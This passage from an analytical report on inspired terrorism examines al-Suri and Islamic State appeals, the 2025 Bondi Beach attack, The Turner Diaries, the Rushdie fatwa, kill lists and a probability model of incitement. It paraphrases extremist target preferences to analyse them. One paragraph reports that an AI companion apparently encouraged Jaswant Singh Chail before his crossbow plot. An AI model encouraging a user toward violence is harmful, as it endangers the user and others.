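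That is good evidence against al-Suri's influence on the insurgency in Iraq, which was an open front in his terms. It has much less bearing on individual attacks abroad, which Etches did not examine.

Etches also argues that a group's behaviour may match a strategist's advice simply because the strategist described accurately how such conflicts go. This point does apply strongly to individual jihad, because a group that cannot easily move trained people across borders has few other ways to strike distant countries, whatever its leaders have read.

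The evidence for al-Suri's influence is strongest for *Inspire*, whose editors acknowledged and reprinted him. It is much weaker for Islamic State. The group disavowed his strategic doctrine, and according to Etches its writers claimed that Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led the Iraqi group until his death in 2006, knew al-Suri's ideas without embracing them. Yet by late 2014 Islamic State had a front in Syria and Iraq and was urging strangers to attack elsewhere, which is roughly the combination al-Suri had proposed. It had its own reasons to do so, including the air strikes and the rivalry with al-Qaeda that Hamming describes. *Inspire* had also already made the method familiar, so Islamic State didn't need to read al-Suri to learn it. He was probably an important source for al-Qaeda's English-language propaganda and at most an indirect one for Islamic State.

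### The Bondi Beach attack

On the evening of 14 December 2025, two gunmen opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration of about 1,000 people at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 and wounding about 40. Police shot dead Sajid Akram, 50, and arrested his son Naveed, then 24. The Jewish Chronicle's *Prosecutors ask for more time in Chanukah Bondi Beach terror attack case* (2026) reports that the son faces 78 charges, including 15 of murder, and has yet to enter a plea. The claims below about the two men's preparations are therefore allegations.

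The attack killed more than twice as many people as all 11 earlier jihadist attacks in Australia combined. Unlike most of them, it involved two attackers, who had six legally owned guns between them and allegedly prepared for months. Capable volunteers can respond to a public call as easily as anyone else.

The gunmen displayed homemade Islamic State flags on their car. Prosecutors will allege that the group's ideology motivated them, according to Xinhua's *Alleged Bondi Beach gunman charged with additional 19 offenses* (2026). Within days Islamic State said in its newsletter that it had inspired the attack.

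On 30 December the Australian Federal Police said they had no evidence that the two Bondi attackers belonged to a wider cell or that anyone else had directed them. The men had spent most of November in the southern Philippines, where groups aligned with Islamic State have long operated. Police found no sign that they had trained there, although the commissioner said she was not suggesting they had gone as tourists. On this evidence Bondi was an inspired attack, even though the son had known Islamic State supporters in Sydney some years earlier.

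A lack of evidence that the suspects were directed does not prove that they acted without direction, especially if they were careful. The head of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, has said they were careful, according to 1News' *Bondi shooters went 'dark to stay off the radar'* (2026). Contact with a planner abroad could still come to light. But police had searched the men's lodgings and seized phones and other devices, so their investigation was more than cursory.

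### The speech of January 2024 and the choice of target

Islamic State was in decline in 2023. It claimed 838 attacks worldwide in the first eleven months, compared with 1,811 the year before. It was also slow to exploit the war in Gaza that began in October, partly because it regards Hamas as an enemy. On 4 January 2024 a new spokesman, Abu Hudhayfah al-Ansari, issued the most explicit call for attacks in the West since al-Adnani's. He centred the call on Gaza and urged sympathisers to attack Jews and Christians. He told them to prefer easy targets over hard ones, civilian over military, and religious over any other. He said such attacks would show that the war was religious.

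Al-Ansari could not choose a volunteer's target, so he published a ranking and hoped that volunteers would follow it, to regain some of the control that a leader gives up by calling publicly for attacks. The ranking was new, since in February 2023 a magazine from Islamic State's Khorasan branch had put police and security guards first and had not mentioned Jewish or religious targets.

A Hanukkah celebration in a public park fits all of al-Ansari's preferences. Before Bondi, only two of Australia's 34 known jihadist plots had included Jewish targets, and one dated from April 2024, three months after the speech. The speech may have led to the choice of target at Bondi, but the chronology does not clearly establish this.

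| Date | Public events and messages | The alleged attackers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | | Sajid Akram obtains a firearms licence |
| September 2023 | | He buys three guns in one day |
| October 2023 | The war in Gaza begins | |
| January 2024 | Al-Ansari's speech | |
| September 2025 | Islamic State's newsletter repeats the call to attack Jewish and Christian gatherings | He buys the last of his six guns |
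| October 2025 | An Islamic State supporter attacks a synagogue in Manchester | Both men practise shooting and record a video about the coming attack on Bondi |
| November 2025 | | Both men travel to the southern Philippines |
| December 2025 | | The attack |

Sajid Akram bought half of the guns before both al-Ansari's speech and the war. He may have had no attack in mind, or he may already have been planning one. If he was already planning one, the speech did not start the plan, though it could still have influenced the choice of target. If the police are right about the video, the men had settled on Bondi by October 2025. No public evidence shows when or why they chose it.

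The war might also explain both the speech and the choice of target. It gave Islamic State a reason to talk about Jews, and it could have given its sympathisers a reason to attack them without anyone's advice. Virginia Bell, who leads Australia's royal commission on antisemitism, observed that the attack followed more than two years of a marked increase in antisemitism across the country (SBS News, *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned*, 2026). Europe had 15 jihadist attacks in the 15 months from October 2023, up from three in the previous 15 months, and the first of them came before al-Ansari had spoken. The gunmen may therefore have chosen a target that matched the speech without ever having heard it.

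Al-Ansari's call also covered most of the places where Jews or Christians gather in the Western world, so some attack was bound to fit it eventually, and people remember the attacks that fit. If he had named one town and one week, and strangers had attacked that town in that week, it would be much stronger evidence that his call had influenced them.

The speech may still have mattered. The flags and the alleged video tie the men to Islamic State's cause, and people who follow a group that closely probably hear what its spokesman wants. But their support for the cause doesn't show that this particular call influenced them. To establish that, investigators would need something like a record that the men had listened to the speech, followed by a change in their plans.

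Such evidence may exist, but the public has not seen it. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026), presented on 30 April, examined the circumstances of the attack, but the public version omits parts of every chapter to protect national security and the criminal case. Hardy (2026), in *Royal commission report doesn't help us start making sense of Bondi terror*, points out that the commission cannot take evidence on anything that might prejudice the trial, including how the attack unfolded. The commission heard much of the evidence about the attack in closed session during hearings that ended in June.

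The head of ASIO complained that in the weeks after the attack, assumptions and opinions "quickly became accepted as facts by some". As of early December 2026, neither the commission nor the prosecution had published anything that contradicted the police statement that there was no evidence that anyone had directed the attack. The commission's final report is due on 18 December. Prosecutors are working through more than 1,500 witness statements before a committal hearing scheduled for 24 February 2027, according to The Express Tribune's *Australian court sets February hearing for accused Bondi Beach gunman* (2026).

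## Has fiction served as a plan for attacks?

At least two sets of American attackers, The Order and Timothy McVeigh, took parts of their plans from William Pierce's novel *The Turner Diaries* (1978). The Order was a neo-Nazi gang active in 1983 and 1984, and McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. It is harder to establish whether the novel made any of these men violent.

Beam's doctrine left volunteers to work out for themselves what to do and when. A novel can give them a character to imitate, a sequence of steps and a justification for killing. A novelist can also show violence leading to victory without having to argue, as an essayist would, that it will work.

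Pierce was a physicist who gave up his career for neo-Nazi politics and founded a group called the National Alliance in 1974. According to Lewis and Ingram, he turned to fiction after Revilo Oliver, a founding member of the anti-communist John Birch Society, told him that the people he wanted to reach weren't reading his dense non-fiction and suggested light, action-filled stories. Oliver sent him *The John Franklin Letters*, a 1959 novel in which underground patriots called the Rangers rescue America from communists. According to *The Turner Legacy* (Berger, 2016), that book had already helped to inspire a short-lived paramilitary group named after the Rangers. Pierce published his own novel in instalments in the National Alliance's newspaper from January 1975. He told his biographer that he put in the violence mainly to keep readers coming back.

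### The plot

Pierce presents the novel as the diary of Earl Turner, an engineer, which a historian publishes long after a race war. The American government, which Pierce portrays as a Jewish conspiracy, confiscates private guns. Turner joins an underground movement called the Organization, whose members rob, counterfeit money, assassinate officials and destroy the FBI's headquarters with a truck bomb. He later joins the Order, the secret circle that controls the Organization. The movement seizes part of California, kills or expels everyone who isn't white, and on the "Day of the Rope" hangs white people it considers traitors. Turner dies flying a nuclear weapon into the Pentagon. In the epilogue, the historian reports that the Organization won and exterminated all non-white people worldwide.

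In his foreword, the historian reveals that the revolution succeeded. Berger points out that this device lets an author promise a utopia without explaining how it would work.

Berger also thinks Pierce gained readers by leaving out most of the ideology. Turner is converted by a book whose contents Pierce never describes, so a racist of any school can imagine his own beliefs in it. Pierce assumes the reader is a white racist and argues only that he should act now. He scorns "talkers" who share Turner's views but do nothing. This shaming of the inactive stands out most in Berger's comparison with older novels of the same kind.

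Readers could not have learned leaderless resistance from Pierce, because the Organization in his novel resembles the pyramid that Beam warned against. A Revolutionary Command orders the FBI bombing, members swear an oath, and a tribunal punishes Turner for letting the police take him alive.

### What The Order took

Robert Mathews, who founded The Order, originally called the group "the Organization". He kept scores of copies of *The Turner Diaries* and recruited Thomas Martinez, a former Klansman, by handing him one. The gang robbed shops, then banks and armoured cars, and later took up counterfeiting, roughly as Turner's cell does in the novel. Its members murdered at least three people, including the Jewish radio host Alan Berg in 1984.

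The Order did not come close to carrying out the rest of the plot. It had about a dozen men at its height and never held territory or set off a general uprising. The FBI infiltrated the gang, whereas in the novel the Organization infiltrates the police. Mathews died in December 1984 in a fire that ended a 36-hour standoff. White supremacists have gathered on the anniversary of his death to honour him, and a former member of the movement, writing for GNET, compares his status as a martyr to the status Pierce gave Turner.

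Mathews was already a militant before Pierce published any of the novel. He led militia groups as a teenager, and the first of them fell apart in 1974. He then seemed to lose interest until he discovered the National Alliance and read its literature avidly. The novel may have helped bring him back, but so may the group's newsletters and the company of its members.

Later gangs could copy the real Order as well as the fictional one. The Aryan Republican Army, which committed at least 22 robberies in the mid-1990s, made a video in which one masked member recommended the novel and another a non-fiction book about Mathews.

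### What McVeigh took

Timothy McVeigh found *The Turner Diaries* in the mid-1980s through a magazine advertisement that asked what readers would do if the government came for their guns. He pressed copies on friends and fellow soldiers and later sold the novel at gun shows. On 19 April 1995 he exploded a truck bomb outside the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. Police found photocopied pages of the novel in his car. In one highlighted passage the narrator, Earl Turner, says the value of an attack lies in its psychological effect, not in the immediate casualties.

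At McVeigh's trial in 1997, the prosecutor called the novel "a blueprint" for the bombing, according to Bruce Hoffman and Jacob Ware, writing for ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague. Pierce disagreed. In *Writer Denies Book Inspired McVeigh* (Richardson, 1997), he said the only real similarity between the two was the truck bomb. He blamed the bombing on the siege of a religious sect at Waco, Texas, which had ended with 76 deaths exactly two years earlier.

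Pierce was partly right, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. McVeigh's grievance was Waco, and he attacked on the anniversary of the siege's end. The novel offered him a type of weapon, a type of target and a theory of what the attack would achieve. "Blueprint" is too strong even for the bomb, since McVeigh altered the design and used other sources.

McVeigh also left out much of the novel's plan. He had an accomplice, Terry Nichols, but no equivalent of the Revolutionary Command to give him orders. He later said that he liked the novel's message about guns and did not share its racism, according to the Southern Poverty Law Center's *The Turner Diaries, Other Racist Novels, Inspire Extremist Violence*. Berger finds this hard to believe, because the story makes little sense without the racism. McVeigh also seems to have ignored Pierce's warnings about strategy. In the novel, Turner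 admits that his cell's bombings have not won over white Americans, and the cell resolves not to strike just for the sake of it. McVeigh probably hoped to start the uprising himself, but the bombing drove many people out of the movement.

By this report's definitions, the Oklahoma City bombing was an inspired attack. Telephone records showed that McVeigh had tried to contact the National Alliance beforehand, but there is no evidence that he met Pierce.

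### Counting the dead

Berger linked the novel to at least 200 murders in at least 40 terrorist attacks and hate crimes up to 2016. He relied on media reports, and the evidence that a killer had read the book or cared about it varies widely. The table sorts his cases by the kind of evidence he gives.

| Evidence of a link | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers imitated the novel, and at least one recommended it to others | The Order; McVeigh and Nichols; the Aryan Republican Army | 171 |
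| An attacker mentioned it in connection with the violence | The murder of James Byrd Jr. in Texas, 1998; David Copeland's bombings in London, 1999 | 4 |
| Accounts say that the attacker read it beforehand, and in some cases that it changed him or drew him in | Larry Wayne Shoemake, Mississippi, 1996; Chevie Kehoe's gang, 1990s; Peter Mangs, Sweden, 2009–2010 | 9 |
| Attackers owned it, linked to it online or had praised it | The National Socialist Underground, Germany; Jason Robida; Paul Ross Evans; Pavlo Lapshyn; Zack Davies; Frazier Glenn Miller | 15 |
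| The attacker had ordered literature from the National Alliance | Thomas Mair, who murdered the British MP Jo Cox in 2016 | 1 |

Oklahoma City accounts for 84% of the total. Half of the other 32 deaths belong to the last two rows, where nothing Berger cites shows that the novel affected what the killer did. (The 32 should probably be 33, because Berger's table lists one victim for Robida and his text describes two.)

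The Counter Extremism Project's *The Turner Diaries’ Ties to Extremists* counts 248 deaths in three attacks, in the United States, Norway and Britain. That figure includes the 77 people Anders Breivik killed in Norway in 2011. Berger calls Breivik's link to the novel speculative, because Breivik did not mention it in his manifesto. Including his attacks adds more deaths to the total than any case on Berger's list except Oklahoma City.

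Police and reporters also tend to look for books. *The Turner Diaries*, a London Review of Books essay written during McVeigh's trial, recalls that Israeli police quickly announced that Yigal Amir, who assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin, had a copy of *The Day of the Jackal*. Investigators do not check how many people own such books and never kill anyone. Berger acknowledges that after Oklahoma City, reporters knew to look for the novel *The Turner Diaries* and not for others. He thinks they have overstated its influence relative to other books, but have also missed cases, because many racist killings get little scrutiny.

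### *Hunter* and *The Monkey Wrench Gang*

Pierce's next novel, *Hunter* (1989), fits leaderless resistance much better. Its hero, Oscar Yeager, starts by murdering interracial couples on his own initiative and only later works with an organisation. Pierce modelled the story on a real murderer, Joseph Paul Franklin, and dedicated the book to him, holding him up as an example to others. Franklin confessed to killing as many as 18 people between 1977 and 1980.

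Yet *Hunter* has had less influence than *The Turner Diaries*, even though most of the attackers linked to *The Turner Diaries* since 1997 have acted alone. Mangs, Lapshyn and Davies all had some connection with both books, so the effect of either is hard to isolate. Mangs shot at immigrants over many months, which resembles Yeager's attacks more than Turner's, but a lone racist with a gun could easily have chosen that method without reading a novel.

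In Edward Abbey's novel *The Monkey Wrench Gang* (1975), four friends in the American Southwest wreck bulldozers, burn billboards and dream of destroying the Glen Canyon Dam. They mean to damage machines, not people. The radical environmental group Earth First!, founded in 1980, took its word for sabotage, "monkeywrenching", from the title. In 1981 its members unrolled a long strip of black plastic down the face of the real dam to look like a crack, and Abbey came to watch.

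Activists did sabotage machinery, and some drove metal spikes into trees to deter loggers. A spike badly injured a Californian sawmill worker in 1987, although nobody proved who had put it there. Even so, the harm to people was tiny compared with the killings by Pierce's readers. Abbey's rule against hurting people may have restrained some of his admirers, but people who objected to killing were also more likely to admire his book. He did not invent this kind of sabotage, since saboteurs in Arizona had been attacking billboards and building sites before he published it.

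### Does the book recruit, select or supply a script?

Hoffman and Ware put sales of *The Turner Diaries* at between 200,000 and 500,000 copies. If 60 of its readers took part in the violence on Berger's list, that would be one for every 3,300 copies at the lowest sales figure, and many other people have read the text free online. Almost all of its readers commit no such violence. The book could still have led a few people to violence, but establishing that would require knowing what they would have done without it.

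To recruit attackers, the novel would have to make some people violent who would not otherwise have been. The most likely example on the list is Shoemake, who shot 11 Black people in Mississippi, killing one. Strømmen reports in *The impact of a racist fable* that his former wife noticed "a distinct difference in him" after he read the novel. But she said this knowing what he had done, and people tend to find turning points when they look back on a murderer's life.

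Experiments offer some support for a weaker effect. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments with about 1,000 participants, published as *It’s the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). They report in Good Authority that people who had just seen scenes from a film about rebellion against a tyranny, such as *The Hunger Games*, were seven to eight percentage points more willing to justify political violence. Violent scenes from a car-racing film had no significant effect, and news coverage of real protests in Thailand had little, so something about the story itself seems to have mattered. But Jones and Paris measured only opinions, and they think such fiction is very unlikely to produce violence without real grievances and opportunities.

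The novel may instead reach people already drawn to violence, who seek it out or receive it from others like them. McVeigh found it in a magazine about mercenaries. Guards at Elohim City, an armed white supremacist compound in Oklahoma, had to read it, so they had joined before reading it. Pierce seems to have wanted this effect, since Turner explains that provocative propaganda attracts militants and drives out the faint-hearted.

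Finally, the novel may give people who are already committed a model to copy, and this possibility has the best evidence. The Order took its names from Pierce. Its robberies are weaker evidence, because many underground groups have robbed banks without reading him.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need dated records, such as orders and private messages, that show whether a man was planning violence before he read the novel. They would also need to compare readers with similar extremists who had not read it. If the novel recruits people to violence, readers should be more likely than non-readers to become violent, even after allowing for their earlier views. If it only attracts people already inclined to violence, that difference should disappear. If it supplies a script, readers' attacks should share unusual details with the plot, even if readers are no more violent than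 non-readers. Nobody appears to have made such a comparison. On present evidence, the novel gave a few committed men a script, and the case that it recruited many others is weak.

Practical guidance in a novel is not enough to inspire attacks, either. In a later classification of dystopian stories, Berger argues that readers are more likely to act when the author shows that people can defeat the regime and explains how. He contrasts *The Turner Diaries* with George Orwell's *1984*, where all resistance fails. But Sam Greenlee's *The Spook Who Sat by the Door* (1969), about a Black uprising, also gives practical guidance, and Berger finds no clear record of violence it inspired. Pierce had an organisation to distribute *The Turner Diaries*, and the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing brought the novel publicity.

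### Fiction in a 2023 court record

In August 2023 a white supremacist murdered Black people at a shop in Jacksonville, Florida, and left writings in which he looked forward to the Day of the Rope, a phrase from the novel. He killed himself, so he was never tried, and what the novel meant to him was not examined in court. His use of the phrase is weak evidence that he had read the book, because it had long circulated as a slogan on social media.

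A British court examined the role of fiction in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail. On Christmas Day 2021, police found Chail, then 19, carrying a loaded crossbow in the private grounds of Windsor Castle and arrested him. He was wearing a metal mask and said he had come to kill the Queen. He had recorded a video in which he called himself Darth Chailus and said he was a Sith, one of the villains of the *Star Wars* films. He said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed Indian civilians.

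*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the order in which these ideas developed. Chail had been angry about the massacre since a visit to Amritsar in 2018, and he conceived the plan early in 2021. By his own estimate, he began to believe he was a Sith in about April 2021, when the Army rejected him. He became psychotic in September at the earliest. In December he started talking to an AI companion, which one psychiatrist thought had encouraged him. The judge found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the mental illness. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in a secure hospital.

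Chail took a name, a costume and some of his talk about destroying old empires from *Star Wars*, but his target and grievance came from British and Indian history. He did not belong to a movement, and the films are not propaganda for one.

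## Who answers a public call to kill?

Very few people answer a public call to kill a named person, and most known attackers already had some tie to the people behind the call. The main exception is Hadi Matar, who stabbed the novelist Salman Rushdie in New York State in August 2022. An Iranian leader had called for Rushdie's death 33 years earlier, about nine years before Matar was born, and nobody has shown that Iran sent him.

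Calls that name a victim are easier to study than the appeals discussed so far. An attack on a named person is much less likely to match a call by chance than an attack on one of al-Ansari's broad classes of target, and researchers can count how many of the named people were harmed.

### The fatwa against Salman Rushdie

Rushdie published *The Satanic Verses* in September 1988. Many Muslims thought that a dream sequence in the novel insulted the Prophet Muhammad. On 14 February 1989 Iranian radio broadcast a fatwa, or religious ruling, by Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader. He condemned Rushdie to death, along with the editors and publishers who had known what was in the book. He called on Muslims anywhere in the world to kill them, and said that anyone who died doing so would be a martyr.

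Iranian officials offered a reward within days. The main bounty came from the 15 Khordad Foundation, which answers to the supreme leader. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Iranian Foundation Behind Bounty on Salman Rushdie* (2022), the foundation raised the bounty from $2.7 million to $3.3 million in 2012 and advertised that the killer would get the whole sum immediately.

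Khomeini died in June 1989 without withdrawing the fatwa. Iran's government distanced itself from it in 1998, and Rushdie gradually came out of hiding. But Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, indicated in 2017 that the fatwa remained in effect.

Some of the violence over the book was unrelated to the fatwa. At least 45 people died in riots, according to ABC News' *Man convicted in terrorism trial over 2022 stabbing of author Salman Rushdie* (2026), and six protesters died in Islamabad two days before Khomeini spoke. The attacks on people connected with the book came later. In July 1991 an assailant stabbed the Italian translator, who survived, and days later someone murdered the Japanese translator, Hitoshi Igarashi, at his university. In July 1993 a mob in Turkey set fire to a hotel where a writer who had translated some of Rushdie's work was staying. The writer escaped, but at least 37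 people died. That October a gunman shot the Norwegian publisher, William Nygaard, three times outside his house in Oslo. Nygaard survived.

### State agents or volunteers?

Some of these attackers may have been agents rather than volunteers answering Khomeini. In August 1989 a young Lebanese man, Mustafa Mazeh, died in a London hotel when his own bomb exploded. A memorial in Tehran honours him as a martyr who died on a mission to kill Rushdie. Many writers link him to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran backs, but no court has examined who sent him.

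The evidence of a state link is strongest in Oslo. Norwegian police took five years to acknowledge any connection with the fatwa, and they dropped the case in 2007 without naming a suspect. They reopened it in 2009 and charged two people in October 2018, two days before the time limit for prosecution ran out. Iran International's *Norway Charges Two Suspects In Assassination Attempt Linked To Iran* (2021) identifies them as a former senior Iranian diplomat and a Lebanese man. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, reports that the Lebanese suspect regularly attended events at the Iranian embassy. PEN International's *Norway* (2024) reports that the investigators concluded they had too little evidence, and that the Oslo district attorney dismissed the case in April 2024. Nygaard's lawyers said they would appeal.

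Nobody has solved Igarashi's murder, and there is no known conviction for the stabbing in Milan. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the attackers of 1991 and 1993 were volunteers or were sent by Iran. If they were volunteers, Khomeini's broadcast had moved several strangers to violence within five years. If Iran sent them, the fatwa may have produced no volunteer who reached a victim for more than three decades, apart from the mob in Turkey.

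### Hadi Matar

Matar was 24 and lived in New Jersey when he stabbed Rushdie 15 times on a stage at the Chautauqua Institution, an arts centre, blinding him in one eye. In an interview from jail, Matar said he admired Khomeini but had read only "a couple pages" of the novel, according to Reuters' *Rushdie attack suspect says he admires Iran's Ayatollah Khomeini* (2022). He had learned of the visit from a tweet. He denied any contact with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, NDTV reported.

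A state jury convicted him of attempted murder and assault in February 2025, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years. That trial dealt mostly with the stabbing itself. His motive came up at a federal trial in July 2026, where the jury convicted him of attempting to provide material support to Hezbollah, committing an act of terrorism transcending national boundaries, and providing material support to terrorists. The court set his sentencing for 3 November, and he faces up to life in prison.

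According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts New Jersey Man of Terrorism Offenses*, Matar spent more than a year researching the fatwa, including whether it was still valid, and discussed it with people in Iran, Australia and Canada. He also edited videos that combined material about the fatwa with a 2006 speech in which Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, endorsed it. In messages described by ABC News, he at first talked of wanting to "expose" Rushdie and only later of killing him. His lawyer argued that the government could not prove what he was thinking.

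A jury can convict someone of trying to support a group that has never heard of him, so the Hezbollah charge doesn't show that the group directed this attack. The contacts abroad matter more. If any of them belonged to Hezbollah or worked for Iran, and encouraged him, the attack was enabled. But prosecutors described them only as individuals, and on the published evidence the attack was inspired.

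Matar's research into the fatwa's validity suggests that the later endorsements mattered. He had grown up long after the original broadcast, and he found online a ruling that Khamenei had recently reaffirmed and that a leader he revered had praised. A clear repudiation from either man might have made him hesitate. Iranian officials have usually said that only Khomeini could have withdrawn the fatwa, a position that spares them the decision because he is dead.

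### Did anyone act for the money?

Nobody appears to have attacked Rushdie, his translators or his publishers for the bounty. According to prosecutors, Matar's messages were about martyrdom and insults to Islam. An Iranian organisation offered him a reward only in February 2023, six months after the attack. MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media, has published the speech in which the organisation's secretary promised Matar or his legal representative about 1,000 square metres of farmland, and more to whoever killed Rushdie.

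The bounty on Salman Rushdie was a weak financial incentive. To collect it, an attacker had to kill a man whom British police guarded for years, escape or leave the money to his heirs, and then persuade a foundation in Iran to pay. Increases in the bounty may have served mainly to put the fatwa back in the news.

Private hiring can attract people for far less. In October 2026 a court sentenced a Norwegian to 20 years for preparing a murder in Britain on Iran's behalf, according to Teraz.sk's *Nóra odsúdili na 20 rokov za prípravu vraždy v Británii* (2026). He was 19, and a Swedish crime network had recruited him while he was gaming online. He agreed to kill for €25,000, Walla's *בשליחות איראן* (2026) reports, which is less than 1% of the bounty on Rushdie. But somebody had approached him and agreed a price with him, and he needed no religious conviction to accept.

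### Al-Qaeda's list and Islamic State's list

In early 2013 al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch published a "wanted" page in its magazine *Inspire*, naming 11 people it accused of offending Islam. One was the editor of the French satirical weekly *Charlie Hebdo*, which had printed cartoons of Muhammad. On 7 January 2015 the brothers Saïd and Chérif Kouachi attacked the paper's office in Paris and killed 12 people. The editor was the only one of the dead who had been named on the page.

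The attack on Charlie Hebdo came 22 months after al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen named the newspaper's editor as a target in its magazine, Inspire, but the attackers' earlier history suggests that they were not simply answering that call. At least one of the Kouachi brothers had travelled to Yemen in 2011 and trained with the branch. During the manhunt, Chérif Kouachi told a French television station that the branch had sent him and that Anwar al-Awlaki had financed him. Al-Awlaki died in September 2011, so if Chérif was telling the truth, the group had given him his task more than a year before the magazine named the editor, and the magazine was advertising a target that al-Qaeda had already chosen. Even if he was exaggerating, his tie to the group was far stronger than a reader's.

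Attackers later struck three events where other people on the page were guests, and wounded one of those guests. None of these attackers is known to have been working for al-Qaeda, and at least some could have been responding to other calls. The remaining seven people seem not to have been attacked since the page appeared.

In 2015 Islamic State published a longer list, with the names, photographs and home addresses of 100 American service members, and urged supporters in the United States to kill them. *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds the list "directly linked to at least one jihadist plot" that year. It also suggests that the list may have led other attackers to choose military targets, which were the focus of seven plots and attacks in 2015. But there is no public report of an attack on anyone named. Most sympathisers who wanted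 to kill a soldier had no reason to look for a particular one. The list may have worked like the previous year's general appeals, with names added to frighten the people on it.

### The campaign against Samuel Paty

In October 2020 Samuel Paty, a history teacher at a school north-west of Paris, showed cartoons of Muhammad in a lesson on free expression. A pupil who had missed the lesson told her father that Paty had ordered Muslims out of the room. From 7 October the father posted messages and videos that named Paty and the school, and an Islamist activist, Abdelhakim Sefrioui, posted a video of his own. Nine days after the first post, Abdoullakh Anzorov, an 18-year-old from another town who had never met Paty, murdered him near the school. Police shot Anzorov dead.

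Anzorov exchanged calls and messages with the father during those nine days, though what they said in the calls is unknown. He was also in touch online with jihadists in Syria. So even in this case, where a stranger acted on something he saw on social media, he had made personal contact before the attack.

Neither the father nor Sefrioui had publicly asked anyone to kill Paty, so neither was a broadcaster as defined earlier. They wanted the school to punish him. French judges still convicted them in December 2024 of taking part in a terrorist conspiracy, and sentenced the father to 13 years and Sefrioui to 15. The court held that by singling Paty out, they had helped create the conditions for an attack. Both men appealed.

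The speed of Paty's murder is frightening. He was killed just over a week after the campaign against him began, whereas Rushdie was attacked three decades after the call to kill him. No government had backed the campaign against Paty, and no one had offered a reward. He was also an ordinary teacher with a known workplace and no bodyguards.

### "Wanted" posters

In the early 1990s, American anti-abortion activists circulated Old West-style wanted posters with doctors' names and photographs. Between March 1993 and July 1994, three doctors who had appeared on such posters were shot dead. At least two of the gunmen belonged to the movement's circles. The first had spent time with a local organiser who had campaigned against the doctor he killed, and another was a well-known activist who publicly defended killing abortion doctors. The other doctor may have been killed in a robbery.

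The American Coalition of Life Activists then produced new posters. A website that used the group's material listed about 200 abortion providers and a similar number of judges, politicians and others, and struck through the names of the dead. Doctors sued, and in 1999 a jury awarded them more than $100 million, which the courts later reduced.

In 2002 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict on liability by six votes to five, in the ruling that Garfinkel cited. The posters contained no explicit threat, but the majority held that because murders had followed earlier posters, a doctor who saw his face on a new one would reasonably take it as a threat, and the people who printed it knew that. The dissenters objected that a threat is a statement about what the speaker or his allies will do. No one had shown that the group controlled the earlier killers, so in their view it had at most encouraged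 unknown people to act, which the constitution protects unless violence is imminent.

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about messages to a singer, the Supreme Court made threats slightly harder to prosecute. Prosecutors must now show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. It is no longer enough to show that a reasonable person would have recognised that risk.

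### Comparing the calls

| Call | Delay before an attack on a named person | Attacker's tie to those behind the call | Named people never attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khomeini's fatwa, 1989 | 33 years, leaving aside the failed London bomber | No known order; discussed the fatwa with people abroad | None of 1, not counting unnamed editors and publishers |
| Al-Qaeda's page, 2013 | 22 months | At least one brother had trained with the group | About 7 of 11 |
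| Islamic State's list, 2015 | No known attack | Does not apply | Apparently all 100 |
| The campaign against Paty, 2020 | 9 days | Calls and messages with the pupil's father | None of 1 |
| Anti-abortion posters, 1990s | Probably under a year in the first case | Two of three killers came from the movement | No full count, but the great majority |

The first four calls named roughly 110 people. Attackers killed two of them and wounded one. Even that rate probably overstates how effective such calls are, because people remember the ones that ended in a death. Extremists have published many other lists, some with thousands of names, that hardly anyone outside the police recalls.

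### What a large audience does

A broadcaster might hope that a large audience will make up for a low response rate. Suppose N people hear a call, and each independently has a small probability p of acting on it. The expected number of attackers is Np. The chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−Np), so the chance of at least one attacker is about 1 − e^(−Np). If a million people hear the call and p is one in a million, the expected number of attackers is 1 and the chance of at least one is about 63%. At the same p, the chance falls to about 10% with 100,000 listeners and rises to about 95% with three million.

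This explains why a broadcaster can be fairly confident of an attack without knowing who will carry it out. It doesn't help much with predicting real attacks, because nobody knows p.

The record of past attacks gives some evidence about the product Np but very little about p itself. Suppose Matar is the only volunteer the fatwa ever produced. If its audience was the world's Muslims, about a billion people in 1989, p was about one in a billion. If the real audience was 10,000 admirers of Khomeini who might seriously have considered it, p was one in 10,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of 100,000 and fit the facts equally well. Np is also uncertain, because a single attacker is statistically compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. The absence of attacks on the 100 service members Islamic State named also does not prove that the call failed, because a call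 expected to produce three attackers would still produce none about 5% of the time.

The value of p also changes with circumstances. Rushdie was much easier to reach in 2022 than in 1990, when he was in hiding. To measure a call's effect, one would also have to subtract the people who would have attacked the same victim anyway. *Charlie Hebdo* was firebombed in 2011, before al-Qaeda published its page.

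The formula still works when listeners differ, because if each person's probability is small, one can use the average. But it also assumes that listeners act independently, and in fact they see the same news and talk to each other. If p is zero in nine years out of ten, and some outrage raises it to ten in a million in the tenth, the average is still one in a million and the expected number of attackers among a million listeners is still one a year. But the chance of any attack in a given year is 10%, not 63%, and when attacks do come, there are about ten of them. Someone who used the simple formula would expect attacks to be spread fairly evenly over the years and be unprepared for ten in one year.

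### Stochastic terrorism

"Stochastic" means random in a way that probability can describe. The risk analyst Gordon Woo was using the phrase "stochastic terrorism" by 2002, in work that modelled attacks statistically, much as insurers model earthquakes. The phrase's popular meaning comes from an anonymous blog post of January 2011, written after a gunman in Arizona wounded a member of Congress and killed six people. The blogger used it to describe mass communication that incites strangers to "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable" violence.

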